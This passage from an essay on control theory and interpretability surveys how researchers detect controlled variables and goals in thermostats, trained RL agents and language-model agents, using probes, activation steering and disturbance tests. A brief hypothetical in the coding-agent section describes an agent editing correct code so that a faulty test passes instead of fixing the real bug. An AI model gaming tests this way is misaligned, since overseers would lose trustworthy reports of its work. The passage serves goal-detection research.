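1. Propose a variable that the system might be controlling, and decide how to measure it.
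2. Apply a disturbance that ought to move the variable, but keep it weak and slow enough for the system to counteract.
3. Work out how far the variable would move without control, and compare this with how far it actually moves.
4. Repeat with rival variables, using disturbances that affect the rivals differently.
5. Stop the system from sensing the best candidate, and check that control fails.

In the heated room, a 20-degree change in outdoor temperature would change the indoor temperature by 20 degrees without feedback, but with feedback the indoor temperature changes by only 0.2 degrees. Heating power fails as a candidate for the controlled variable because it changes by enough to offset the other 19.8 degrees.

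The temperature in the middle of the room is harder to rule out as the controlled variable, because it normally matches the temperature at the sensor. Kennaway's example of a candle beside a thermostat shows which of the two is controlled. If the candle warms the sensor by 2 degrees and $d$ is zero, the sensor settles at 19.82 °C and the rest of the room at 17.82 °C. The candle would have raised the sensor's temperature by 2 degrees if the heater hadn't responded. Instead, the sensor's temperature rose by only 0.02 degrees and the room became almost 2 degrees colder, so the heater controls the temperature at the sensor. Someone who didn't know about the thermostat might look for a mechanism by which the heater detects candles.

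Powers ran a version with four cursors on one screen. Each cursor had its own random disturbance, and a single handle moved all four. The participant secretly chose one to hold steady. Powers compared each cursor's expected variance with its observed variance, using an index that is zero for an uncontrolled variable and negative for a stabilised one. The chosen cursor typically scored between −4 and −9, and the others scored close to zero over ten-minute runs. Covering the chosen cursor with cardboard ended control, but covering the others had no effect.

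The same screen had at least 16 things that could be controlled, including the difference in height between two cursors. A researcher who tested only individual cursors would have missed control of that difference, because both cursors move while the difference stays fixed.

A ball in a bowl resists a push even though no controller is acting on it, so resistance alone doesn't show that a variable is controlled. The researcher also needs to find an output that changes to oppose the disturbance. Kennaway adds that the system may be sensing something close to the variable the researcher measures, rather than that variable itself.

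### Applying the test to text

Suppose the researcher suspects that a coding agent is controlling the number of failing tests, with a set point of zero. This candidate is convenient because software can count failures. For a candidate such as "the README is clear", she would need a grader to score the text, and two graders might define two different variables.

To disturb the controlled variable, a researcher could have another program reintroduce a bug while the agent is working. She should avoid announcing the bug in a message, since the agent may treat "the login test is failing again" as a new request, which would change the target as well as the controlled variable. The agent also needs time to rerun the tests. If it has already ended its turn, the loop is open and she will see no correction, even if the agent was controlling the variable a minute earlier.

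The comparison without control is easier to make here than in a house. She can copy the project, insert the same bug and replay the commands from an undisturbed run. The replayed commands can't respond to the bug, so the number of tests failing at the end is the movement to expect without control. Since a model's outputs vary from run to run, she needs many runs of both kinds.

Finding good rival candidates for the controlled variable is harder. An agent that repairs a bug may be controlling the number of failing tests or the correctness of the program. To separate the two, the researcher could add a bug that no test covers and a faulty test that rejects correct code. If the agent changes the correct code to satisfy the faulty test and leaves the real bug alone, the number of failing tests is the better candidate. But the agent may never have come across the real bug, so the researcher should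 also show it the program's wrong output. Each further rival needs its own disturbance, and a language task has many more possible rivals than a task with four cursors.

The last step is to hide the test results. An agent can often get the same information by reading the code or writing its own tests, so continued control wouldn't rule the candidate out. (One can also run the test inside a model, by steering an activation and watching whether the model recovers.)

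### Whether the set point belongs to the system

A successful test identifies a controlled variable and roughly the value at which the system holds it, but doesn't show that anything in the system represents that value. Powers believed that in living things a reference signal does. He placed this signal inside the organism, where an experimenter can't reach it directly, and considered it another name for purpose. When he asked people to hold the cursor at "some other position", they picked one and held it as accurately as before, so neither the apparatus nor the experimenter had set the value.

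Physiologists disagree about whether body temperature works this way. Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Situating homeostasis in organisms*, trace the dispute back to a model that Hammel proposed in 1965:

$$R - R_0 = \alpha\,(T_h - T_{set})$$

Here $R$ is the metabolic rate, $R_0$ its basal level and $T_h$ the temperature of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. Hammel suggested that neurons insensitive to temperature specify $T_{set}$. His equation has the same ambiguity as the heater's rule, because a change in $R_0$ can offset a shift in $T_{set}$. It gives a definite set point only if one measures $R_0$ separately.

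Some physiologists now use "set point" only to mean that the body behaves as if it had one. Romanovsky would drop the term. He argues that separate loops, each with its own sensors and thresholds, drive responses such as heat production, and that body temperature settles at a balance point between them. A room with one device that heats below 19 °C and another that cools above 21 °C would likewise stay near 20 °C, though neither device has a 20 °C setting. Kanosue and colleagues accept the separate loops but object that a "balance point" could be any temperature at which the body stabilises, whether or not anything regulates it. They prefer the term "regulated temperature".

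Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, argues that whether a controller has to track its set point internally depends on the type of controller. The Watt governor, which regulates an engine's steam supply, is a proportional controller. The engine settles at a slightly different speed for each workload, and nothing inside the governor corresponds to a desired speed. A cruise control with an integrator accumulates deviations from the desired speed, so Weinberger concludes that it has to track its set point internally.

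Unlike the proportional heater, an integrating heater with a target of 20 °C settles at exactly 20 °C in any steady weather, so the target can be read from the room's temperature. But the target may still be a constant in the weights, and a probe can't learn a value that never varies. To locate it, a researcher would have to change part of the network and see the room settle at a different temperature. In the proportional heater, even that result would be ambiguous, because adding 99 to the standing output has exactly the same effect as raising the set point by one degree.

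### Tight and loose control

A probe may fail on the heater only because the heater keeps the room's temperature so steady. With a gain of 1, the temperature would vary between 5 and 15 °C in the same weather, and thermometer errors of 0.1 °C would hardly matter. Coding agents often control things this loosely. During a large change to a program, the number of failing tests might climb from 0 to 40 and take an hour to fall back. That would give a probe plenty of variation to learn from, so a probe's failure on a tightly controlled room would be a poor reason not to try one on the agent.

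A probe's success on the heater can be just as misleading, because the researcher could vary the heater's target freely. Suppose training has left the agent with a firm limit, such as never editing files outside the project folder. Almost every log will contain zero such edits, and the limit itself will never change, so the logs have too little variation to train a probe for either one. The researcher could pressure the agent into breaking the limit, but its activations might then differ from those in ordinary work.

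An agent can be loose about tests and strict about permissions, so a researcher can't tell from the model's size or general competence whether a probe will work. She needs to know how much each variable changed during data collection, and whether its target changed separately. She can check how much this matters in a small trained agent by comparing probes trained on its normal behaviour with probes trained on inputs she has chosen.

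## Experiments on small trained agents with known goals

Researchers who train a small agent write its reward function and can read the true state of its environment at every step. They can also push the agent into situations it would never reach by itself. But they can't be certain of the agent's goal from the reward alone, because a network can earn a reward while pursuing something else.

### Eating, balancing and reaching

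Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, trained a close relative of the heater, an agent that has to keep its energy at zero. At each step the energy $x$ changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.05 + 0.12\,I_t$$

where $I_t$ is 1 if the agent eats and 0 if it doesn't. Food sits behind one of three levers, which delivers it nine times out of ten, and occasionally the food moves to a different lever. The agent dies if its energy reaches −1 or 1. Starting from zero, an agent that never ate would starve in 20 steps, and one that ate at every step would die of overeating after 15. To stay near zero, the agent has to eat on about 42 per cent of steps.

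The network is recurrent, so it carries a memory from one step to the next. When its inputs included its own previous action, it learned to follow the food and control its energy. Without that input, it survived for long only if the food stayed put. Yoshida reports the agent's behaviour and survival times but not its activations. Even with the activations, a probe couldn't have learned the set point, because it was zero throughout.

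In the pendulum task, a motor has to swing a rod up and hold it upright. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) uses the reward

$$R = -\theta^2 - 0.1\,\dot\theta^2 - 0.001A^2$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from upright, $\dot\theta$ the speed of rotation and $A$ the torque. Only a motionless, upright rod with the motor off escapes all three penalties. The set point is therefore built into the reward, and the network never receives it as an input.

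In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) did some early work on what the neurons in such networks do. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict the neuron's output from the pendulum's angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $\dot\theta$. Each path through the tree gives a rule, such as "the rod is left of upright and turning clockwise". They then scored how closely each neuron's activity matched a single rule, and compared six network designs. In the design that scored best, the neurons roughly divided the pendulum's possible states into quadrants. One neuron responded both to clockwise swings in the lower half and to a particular direction of rotation near the top. A researcher looking for a neuron that tracked only the angle would not have found one.

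Wang and colleagues knew what the task required but had no correct list of strategies to check the neurons against, so they built a substitute list from the decision trees. A high score therefore means that rules about angle and speed describe the neurons neatly, which is weaker than showing that the network follows those rules. The method also can't find a variable that the researchers left out of the trees, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They applied it to a simulated running robot and a lane-following car as well, but three years later *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) still found relatively little interpretability work on robots.

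Later pendulum work relies more on intervention. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions* uses 100,000 interventions on one policy, with 100 episodes for each and 200 steps per episode, to learn a simplified causal model of what determines the reward. That is two billion steps, which is practical for a simulated pendulum but not for an agent that takes minutes to run a test suite. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control* (2026) fits a model with two matrices, one for the state and one for the action, to recordings of agents that balance a pole on a cart or land a spacecraft, without using the agents' activations. On the cart task, better agents had more stable trajectories, and the matrices revealed changes during training that did not appear in the reward. However, such a fit describes the agent and its environment together, so it can't show what the network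 represents.

Lago (2026), in *Mechanistic Foundations of Goal-Directed Control*, looks for causal circuits in a model of how infants learn to reach. The agent sees two dots on a line, a goal and a cursor, and moves the cursor with a hidden two-jointed arm whose position it can only feel. The controlled variable is the gap between the dots. Lago built the network from separate modules, one of which is a gate that switches between reactive control, which corrects errors as they appear, and prospective control, which acts on predictions. The gate uses prediction errors from the last $k$ steps. With $k$ of 4 or less, its setting hardly depended on how much precision the task demanded. With $k = 32$, it favoured prospective control when the demands were low and reactive control when they were high. (Lago describes this pattern at $k = 8$ as weak in one place and fully resolved in another, so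 the exact threshold is unclear.)

At a fixed level of difficulty, the gate's confidence rose from 0.5 along a curve that a simple moving average predicted well, especially at $k = 32$. But when Lago replaced the gate with a moving average, confidence stayed at 0.50 for every level of difficulty, so the average could not perform the gate's function despite matching its behaviour over time. This replacement test is worth copying. The experiment provides less evidence about how to find mechanisms, because Lago had built the gate and knew where it was, and did not use a probe for the controlled variable.

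### What recurrent networks remember

By Wentworth's theorem, a memory with no spare capacity has to keep the beliefs that later decisions depend on. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022), Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst measured how close ordinary training comes to this. In one task, a sign at the start of a corridor 50 squares long tells the agent whether to turn up or down at the far end to find a treasure, and the agent has to remember the direction until it gets there.

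Lambrechts and colleagues trained five kinds of recurrent network to predict future reward in a task where the agent can be in 51 positions in each of two layouts. Complete knowledge of the state is therefore $\log_2 102 = 6.67$ bits, one for the layout and 5.67 for the position. They used a separate network to estimate the mutual information between each network's memory and the correct belief, which is the probability of each state given everything the agent has seen. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and none with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. Across this task and four others, including harder corridors and a walk over a mountain with a noisy altimeter, the correlation between mutual information and reward ranged from 0.53 to 0.82.

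Five bits seems like a lot when the agent only needs to remember one bit from the sign. The training objective probably explains the difference. Rewards lose 2 per cent of their value for every step of delay, so a treasure worth 4 is worth only about 1.5 from 50 steps away. A network has to track its position to predict that value, even if it could choose the right moves without doing so. Lambrechts and colleagues note that predicting rewards usually takes more information than acting well. What a probe finds in a network may therefore reflect what the network was trained to predict, and not just what it needs to reach its goal.

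They also added variables that had nothing to do with the task, each drifting at random, and gave the agent noisy readings of them. During training, the memory gained information about the relevant variables and lost information about the irrelevant ones, and both trends continued long after the agent had reached its best performance. But with four irrelevant variables in the corridor task, the memory still held more information about them than about the agent's position and the treasure, because random drift generates so much information. Ranking variables by how much information the memory held about them would therefore have picked the wrong ones, and the change in that information over training was a better guide to which variables were relevant.

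Mutual information measures any kind of dependence, including encodings that a linear probe can't read, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the information. It fell when the agents acted more randomly, although it rose over training even when their actions were fully random.

### Hidden states that reward failed to teach

In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) asks a similar question about networks that receive only one reward, at the end of each episode. The hidden state belongs to an automaton, a machine with a few states and a rule for how each symbol changes its state. In the parity task, for instance, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the state records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At each step, there is a one-half probability that the agent chooses the symbol; otherwise, the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the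 state, and it earns a reward of 1 if the final state is an accepting one.

Since the automaton is known, Allchin can compute the best possible success rate by working backwards from the end. If $V(q, r)$ is the chance of success from state $q$ with $r$ steps left, then

$$V(q,r) = \tfrac12 \max_a V(\delta(q,a),\,r-1) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_a\,V(\delta(q,a),\,r-1)$$

where $\delta(q,a)$ is the state that follows $q$ after symbol $a$. In the parity task, an agent that controls the last symbol can always win, and otherwise the result is a coin toss, so the best possible rate is 75 per cent. Random play wins half the time, or 0.67 of the optimum.

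Allchin trained small recurrent networks on 153 randomly generated automata, five times each, and fitted a linear probe for the automaton's hidden state. The probe is scored by how much of the possible improvement it achieves over always guessing the most common state. If that state occurs 40 per cent of the time and the probe is right 64 per cent of the time, the score is 0.24/0.60, or 0.4. For 106 automata, the average score was below 0.5, which Allchin counts as a failure to recover the state. The networks were big enough for the task, since networks of the same kind learned the states almost perfectly when given the correct labels.

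A linear probe might have missed a state that the network stored in a more complicated way, so Allchin tried a small nonlinear probe, and 103 of the 106 failures remained. The original probes had also been trained on the agents' own play, which visits some states more often than others. Allchin therefore fed random play to the same networks and fitted new linear probes. Of the 106 failures, 102 remained, and ten other automata also failed, for a total of 112. The agents' play had made the probes for those ten look better than they were. On average, the agents had visited at least 93 per cent of the states, so checking that every state appeared in the data would have missed most of the problem.

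| Probe | Data | Original failures that remain | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Agent's own play | 106 | 106 |
| Nonlinear | Agent's own play | 103 | 103 |
| Linear | Random play | 102 | 112 |
| Nonlinear | Random play | 100 | 109 |

The number of failures also depends on the cut-off, ranging from 86 at a score of 0.3 to 116 at 0.7. More importantly, most of these agents were bad at the task. Their median success was 0.48 of the optimum, and only two of the 106 reached 0.85. A better probe would probably have found little in their networks, so the failures are mostly evidence about training.

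Most failures came from permutation automata, in which no symbol sends two states to the same state. Agents failed to learn the state for 86 of these 103 automata, compared with 20 of the other 50. Allchin offers a possible reason. In the parity task, a single random symbol makes even and odd equally likely, whatever the agent chose earlier. If the agent's later choices don't respond to what it sees, an early choice can affect the expected reward only when the agent controls every later step. With ten steps to go, the chance of that is less than 0.1 per cent, so early in training the reward carries almost no information about early choices.

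When the agent had to end the sequence with 1000, a probe could read the state well, but the agent reached only 0.41 of the optimum. On a similar task, Allchin edited the activations along the direction the probe had found. The agent's action changed as predicted in 4 to 47 per cent of cases, depending on the training run, compared with 4 to 7 per cent for a random direction. In two of the five runs, the edit did no better than an edit along a random direction. The same training procedure can therefore produce some networks that use a readable state and others that show no sign of using it.

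Allchin also tried the tasks on Qwen2.5, a family of language models, with the symbols written as text. Before a three-billion-parameter model was trained on the task, a linear probe identified the state of a seven-state counter after eight steps with 87 per cent accuracy, compared with about 14 per cent by chance. During training, one run's reward collapsed to below the level of random play while its probe remained 78 per cent accurate. A probe that beats chance is evidence of learning in a small network that starts from random weights, but probe results from a pretrained model have to be compared with those from the same model before training.

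### A maze network with two goals

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to find a goal inside a trained agent. It studies a convolutional network (a kind often used for images) with 3.5 million parameters, which another group had trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right corner. Going to the cheese and going to the top right therefore earned almost the same reward, so the reward alone doesn't show which of the two the network learned to do.

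The network learned to pursue both the cheese and the corner. Mini and colleagues varied the cheese's position in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the two split, and the network went to the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. Using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, they could predict its choice 82.4 per cent of the time, with about 38 per cent fewer errors than always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for the length of the walk, so cheese seems to attract the network partly by being nearby on the screen. These distances leave much of the network's behaviour unexplained, but they show that its goal depends on context.

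About halfway through the network is a layer with 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. The researchers looked at these grids and found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. Because this was only a correlation, they replaced the channels' activations with activations from other mazes. If the channels carried only the position of the cheese, activations from a maze with cheese in the same place would change nothing. Those replacements changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 11 per cent of 200 mazes, compared with 40 per cent when the cheese was in a different place. The channels therefore mostly carry the position of the cheese, along with something else.

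Mini and colleagues then set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, out of 32,768 in the layer. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese, though places far from the usual route to the top right were harder to target. They measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step along the direct path to the target. On 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. For a path of 20 steps, these scores would mean chances of roughly 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 1,400 of reaching the target without a wrong step. The network can recover from wrong steps, so it arrives more often than that, but the edits clearly give only partial control. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network has other, undiscovered cheese-seeking circuits.

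Steering was also asymmetric. The researchers computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top right corner worked only when added. In the heater, one would expect a direction for "two degrees warmer" to work in reverse as well. In the maze network, a researcher who tested only one sign could have judged either vector a success or a failure, depending on which sign they chose.

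In later experiments, researchers try to avoid confusing the cheese with the corner. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses mazes in which the goal is an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, and some mazes contain a distractor that gives no reward. There are 12 possible objects, so researchers can choose what the goal and the distractor have in common and then see which features the agent learned to follow.

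### Several targets in the same channels

A follow-up to the maze work used Heist, a game in which the agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before it can reach a gem. The network used the same channels for all of these targets, although the researchers had expected separate ones, as the cheese channels might suggest. When they put different objects in the same place, the activations rose and fell together over the episode, with correlations above 0.9, but at different levels. Activations were negative at places the agent still had to visit, and moved towards zero as it collected each object.

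In a maze without locks, where the agent could go directly to any object, it took the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key 94 per cent of the time. For the red key, the best offset in that layer, −5.8, worked 52 per cent of the time, while an offset of +0.30 in an earlier layer worked 75 per cent of the time. The researchers found these values by trying many, and couldn't predict which offset would lead to which key. A successful offset therefore doesn't show how the network normally selects its target. In a more convincing test, the researchers set activations to zero, a value within their normal range, in parts of the maze, and the agent reliably avoided those parts even though nothing blocked its way.

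Sparse autoencoders didn't separate the targets either. With four times as many features as channels, they preserved almost all of the agent's performance, but single features could still redirect it towards several different objects. The researchers concluded that the network encodes targets by strength of activation. That fits how autoencoders work, since one feature that varies in strength is a simpler description than four that switch on and off. Someone who recorded only which features were active would miss the target, because the autoencoder captures it in how strongly they activate.

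Probe accuracy also depends on the layer. In Heist, linear probes for the current target were 99 per cent accurate in the third convolutional layer but 20 per cent accurate, no better than chance, in the last layer. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a six-layer transformer that learned to predict the behaviour of agents with a series of subgoals. The transformer's training data had no subgoal labels, but linear probes could decode the subgoals from deep layers. After long training, probes close to the output became less accurate.

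### Comparing a probe with the raw observation

The maze and Heist agents can see their targets on the screen, so a probe that identifies the target from the network's activations might be computing it from information that the network only passed along. The usual check is to train the same kind of probe on the agent's raw observation. If that probe is equally accurate, the original probe's accuracy is not evidence that the network computed anything.

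This check changed the result for a transformer agent with about five million parameters that plays Craftax, a simplified Minecraft-like game about gathering resources, making tools and fighting monsters. Linear probes on the agent's activations predicted several candidate goals accurately, but so did linear probes on the observation, because the map and inventory usually make it obvious what to do next. When the researchers steered the agent along the probes' directions, it did not pursue other goals.

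*Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, from a test of how well a representation of the goal predicts the travel time to it in a large maze. A nonlinear probe scored between 0.997 and 0.999 on the learned representation, on the goal's two raw coordinates, and on a random scrambling of those coordinates. The goal's position fixes its distance from everywhere else in the maze, so any representation that identifies the goal contains the information needed to work out the travel time. The same doubt applies to the distance probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*.

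*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same comparison to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and concludes that this agent does form internal plans. The probes had to predict where the agent would later move and in which directions it would push the boxes, which the board does not directly show. They had only 160 or 1,440 parameters, which left them little capacity to solve the puzzle themselves.

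A tie between a probe on the activations and a probe on the raw observation doesn't prove that the network lacks a goal representation. The heater receives its target as an input and uses it, but a probe on the raw inputs would recover the target perfectly, so no probe on the activations could do better. In the Craftax agent, the failed steering is therefore stronger evidence than the tie. Probes are better suited to memory tasks such as the corridor and the automata, where the current observation doesn't contain the answer. If the activations contain it, the network must have stored or computed it.

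The Craftax researchers had more success changing weights. They trained copies of the agent on other rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, then copied the most useful of the changed weights into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the five million weights was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy. This shows that a new goal can fit into a small part of the network, but it doesn't show that the old goal was stored there. The researchers suspect that the copied weights strengthen reflexes for particular tasks, and they found no general planner that they could direct toward a goal of their choice.

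### One variable in one place

Retargeting an agent would be easy if it kept its goal in one activation, separate from everything else. The maze network comes closest to this, but it represents the cheese's position in at least 11 channels. If a researcher ablated channel 55 and the network still found the cheese, she might wrongly conclude that the channel didn't matter. In Heist, a search for a separate channel for each target would have found none. In Craftax, the representation she was looking for might not exist. Since goals aren't stored this simply even in agents that have never processed a word, language can't explain all of the difficulty with larger models.

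The particular failures seen in these agents may not carry over to language models. Convolutional networks keep maps of the screen, so they can naturally mark a goal by its place on a map, but language models have no such maps built in. The evidence is also thin, since Mini and colleagues saw similar behaviour in over a dozen maze networks but traced the channels in only one, and most of the Heist results come from a single stage of training.

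The lessons about method are more likely to transfer, because they don't depend on how a network is built. In any model, a probe's accuracy can come from information in the input or from patterns in the behavior of the agent that produced the data, and a formula that fits a mechanism may not work in its place. These experiments also show that the remedies are practical, at least when episodes take little compute to run.

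None of these experiments combines all the remedies in an agent that holds a variable at a changing target against disturbances. Yoshida's energy agent would be a good candidate. A researcher could choose a new set point for each run and show it to the agent only at the start, like the sign in the corridor, so that later observations wouldn't contain it. She would also have to disturb the energy occasionally so that it differed from the set point. If steering along the probe's direction then moved the energy to a new level, and the agent kept it there when the food moved, that would be good evidence that the direction represents the set point.

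## Language-model agents given a target in words

A researcher can change a language model's target by editing a sentence in its prompt, so she knows the target as well as she knew the toy heater's. But the model is a large pretrained network that reads text. If a method that worked on the heater fails on the model, uncertainty about the target can't be the reason.

### A language model in charge of a heater

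Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) came close to repeating the heater example. They asked five language models to control the air temperature $T$ in a box measuring 50 × 50 × 60 cm, using a heater and a fan. They model the box as

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{H}{\rho V C_p} - \frac{F(T - T_{amb})}{V}$$

Here $H$ is the heating power, $F$ the airflow through the fan and $T_{amb}$ the temperature outside the box, while $V$, $\rho$ and $C_p$ are the volume, density and heat capacity of the air inside. Once a minute for about six hours, the model received the two temperatures and a changing set point. It replied with a heater level between 0 and 1, a decision to turn the fan on or off, and a short explanation.

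The researchers wrote much of the controller into the prompt. They explained that the heater raises the temperature and the fan lowers it, defined the error as $e = T - T_{sp}$, and asked for smaller control values when the error was small. These instructions roughly describe a proportional rule, so a model could do well just by following them.

Qwen-3, with 14 billion parameters, did best, with an average error of 0.086 °C. GPT-4o and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral stayed within 1 °C on average, though Mistral lagged 15 to 20 minutes behind the set point. The two smallest models, Gemma-3 and Phi-4 Mini, left the box several degrees too cold for most of the run. Østensen and colleagues moved the set point but left environmental disturbances to future work, so their experiment mostly shows that models can track a target rather than hold a temperature despite disturbances.

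In another version, the researchers told the models that their first priority was to use the heater as little as possible and their second was to match the set point. Qwen-3 still kept its average error below 0.1 °C. Mistral almost stopped heating, and its average error rose to 6.5 °C, which Østensen and colleagues count as a failure to balance the two objectives. But Mistral's behaviour arguably fits the stated priorities better than Qwen-3's, since putting low heater use first means leaving the heater off. (Mistral also ran the fan, which cools the box, so it had probably misunderstood something as well.) Even when the researcher writes the target, the ground truth can depend on how one reads it. This ambiguity doesn't arise with the toy heater, which receives its target as a number.

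The smaller models' explanations sometimes contradicted the physics or their own actions. With the box at 25 °C and a set point of 20 °C, Phi-4 Mini wrote that it would increase the heater to reduce the temperature, and turned the heater to full. With the box exactly at the set point, it wrote that no action was necessary but switched on the fan. Østensen and colleagues accept that a model's explanation may not reflect how it chose its action. They didn't examine activations, so they can't tell whether Phi-4 Mini got the sign of the error wrong, or got it right but misunderstood what heaters do.

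They also let Qwen-3 and GPT-4o call a tool that simulated the next ten minutes under a proposed plan. With the tool, Qwen-3 held the temperature more smoothly and used the heater and fan less. In this version, ordinary software contains the model of the box's dynamics and returns its predictions as text, so a researcher who searched only the network's activations could easily miss that model.

### Two quantities at once

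Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026), in *BioBlue*, reduced the control task to a few lines of arithmetic. A level $H_t$ changes at each step according to

$$H_{t+1} = H_t + a_t + \Delta_t$$

where $a_t$ is the amount the model chooses to consume, which can't be negative, and $\Delta_t$ is a random whole number from −5 to 3. The level falls by 1 per step on average, so the model has to consume about one unit per step and wait whenever the level is too high. It earns a point for each unit it consumes. If the level is more than 10 away from the target, it also loses ten points for every unit of deviation.

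Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini mostly kept a single level near its target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose then gave them two such levels, each with a target of 100 and its own random changes, and both models sometimes drove one level far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini did well for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second level although it was already too high, and by step 100 that level was 227 above target. In another run, it added 325 units in a single step when the second level was already more than 10,600 above target, which earned 325 points and a penalty of about 110,000. Throughout, it kept the first level close to target.

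The two levels don't affect each other, so the second task is just the first one done twice. The models also had plenty of room left in their context windows when they failed. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose their examples to illustrate kinds of failure and give no overall failure rates. Both models date from 2024, so we can't infer from these results how often a current model would fail.

Proposed explanations are that the models imitate their own earlier actions, fall back on maximising when uncertain, or treat separate rewards as a sum, and that long repetitive runs shift their activations. Results from a different task support the imitation explanation. The model had to divide ten units per step between two totals that started at 110 and 120, and it earned more by keeping them equal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku moved from an even split to 6–4, then 7–3, then 8–2, which brought the totals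 to 149 and 151. A controller would then have returned to an even split. Claude continued to 9–1 and then to 10–0, which it repeated until the end, when the totals were 1,076 and 154. Its actions look more like the continuation of a number sequence than a response to the remaining error.

This is only evidence about behaviour, as Pihlakas and Kuriakose say. When GPT-4o mini started adding too much, it may have stopped representing the target of 100, or it may have represented the target and the excess correctly while some other process chose the action. A researcher could probe for the excess at that step. The model also received the full history of the run at every step, although it didn't strictly need it, so a simpler test would be to delete that history just before the failure and leave the rules and current levels in place. If the model then stopped adding, its record of earlier actions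 was probably the cause.

### From digits to activations

The toy heater receives the temperature as a single number and multiplies it by the first layer's weights. When the room warms from 19.9 to 20.0 °C, the inputs to that layer's units shift slightly, in proportion to the change.

A language model receives "19.9" as tokens, perhaps "19", "." and "9", though models split numbers differently. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, in a table learned in training. With this split, a change from 19.9 to 20.0 replaces two of the three tokens, while a change from 20.0 to 20.1 replaces only one. The input format doesn't make nearby temperatures look similar, so the model must have learned from how people use numbers in text that they are close.

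Models do learn a lot about numbers this way. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that a probe can recover a whole number from its token's embedding with very high accuracy if the probe assumes a code made of waves. In such a code, the model represents a number $n$ by its position on several circles,

$$n \mapsto \left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

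with a different period $T$ for each circle. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 share a position, so that circle gives the last digit, and circles with longer periods tell the three numbers apart. A linear probe for $n$ could do badly on such a code even if it identified every number exactly, because the coordinates rise and fall as $n$ increases.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extends this to numbers in ordinary sentences, using probes on every layer of six models. The wave-based probes worked well in most layers, and most of the accuracies below 80 per cent were in the first or last layer. However, researchers disagree about how models encode numbers. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) cites evidence for a logarithmic scale, a linear scale, and a separate circle for each digit. In its own analysis, differences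 in log-magnitude account for 55 to 63 per cent of the variation in the distances between number representations, and differences in digit count account for 8 to 15 per cent. More than one of these descriptions could therefore be partly right.

A probe's good fit can also be misleading. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) describes linear probes that predict the base-2 logarithm of a number from Mistral-7B's activations and explain more than 99.8 per cent of the variance, but it says this fit is possible only because the probes are overfitted to very specific prompt formats. Even without overfitting, a fit this close might be too coarse for control. If the logarithms in the test data have a standard deviation of 3, the probe's typical error in the logarithm is about 0.13. That is roughly 10 per cent of the number itself, or 2.5 degrees at 26 °C.

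Waves in the activations don't guarantee a usable code. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compares a transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network. The LSTM's number embeddings had a stronger wave with period 10 than the transformer's, but they scored about a hundred times lower on a measure of how well they separated numbers by last digit, because other variation masked the wave.

A controller also needs the difference between the reading and the target. The toy heater can compute it with one positive and one negative weight. A language model first has to bring the two numbers together through attention, then compute the difference from however it represents them internally. Probes that recover single numbers provide no evidence of how it does this, or of how it tracks a quantity that isn't written down, such as the number of characters in the current line.

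### Looking for the goal in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues examined GPT-OSS-20B's activations as well as its behaviour. They asked the model to reach a goal on a square grid in as few steps as possible. The grids had 7 to 15 squares per side and ranged from open floors to mazes. At every step, the model received the whole grid as text, with an A for its position, a G for the goal and a # for each wall, and chose one of four directions.

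The researchers compared the agent's moves with the best possible ones. On the smallest grids, 97.3 per cent of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7 per cent on the largest. All its moves were optimal on open floors, but only 66.6 per cent were in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This rules out some simple explanations of the agent's moves, such as a habit of heading for one corner, which had complicated the results for the maze network trained on cheese.

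Arghal and colleagues used a probe to find out what the model represented about the grid. They trained the probe to predict what was on a square from the square's coordinates and the model's activations at the last three tokens of the prompt, before the model started to reason. They then applied the probe to every square to draw a map.

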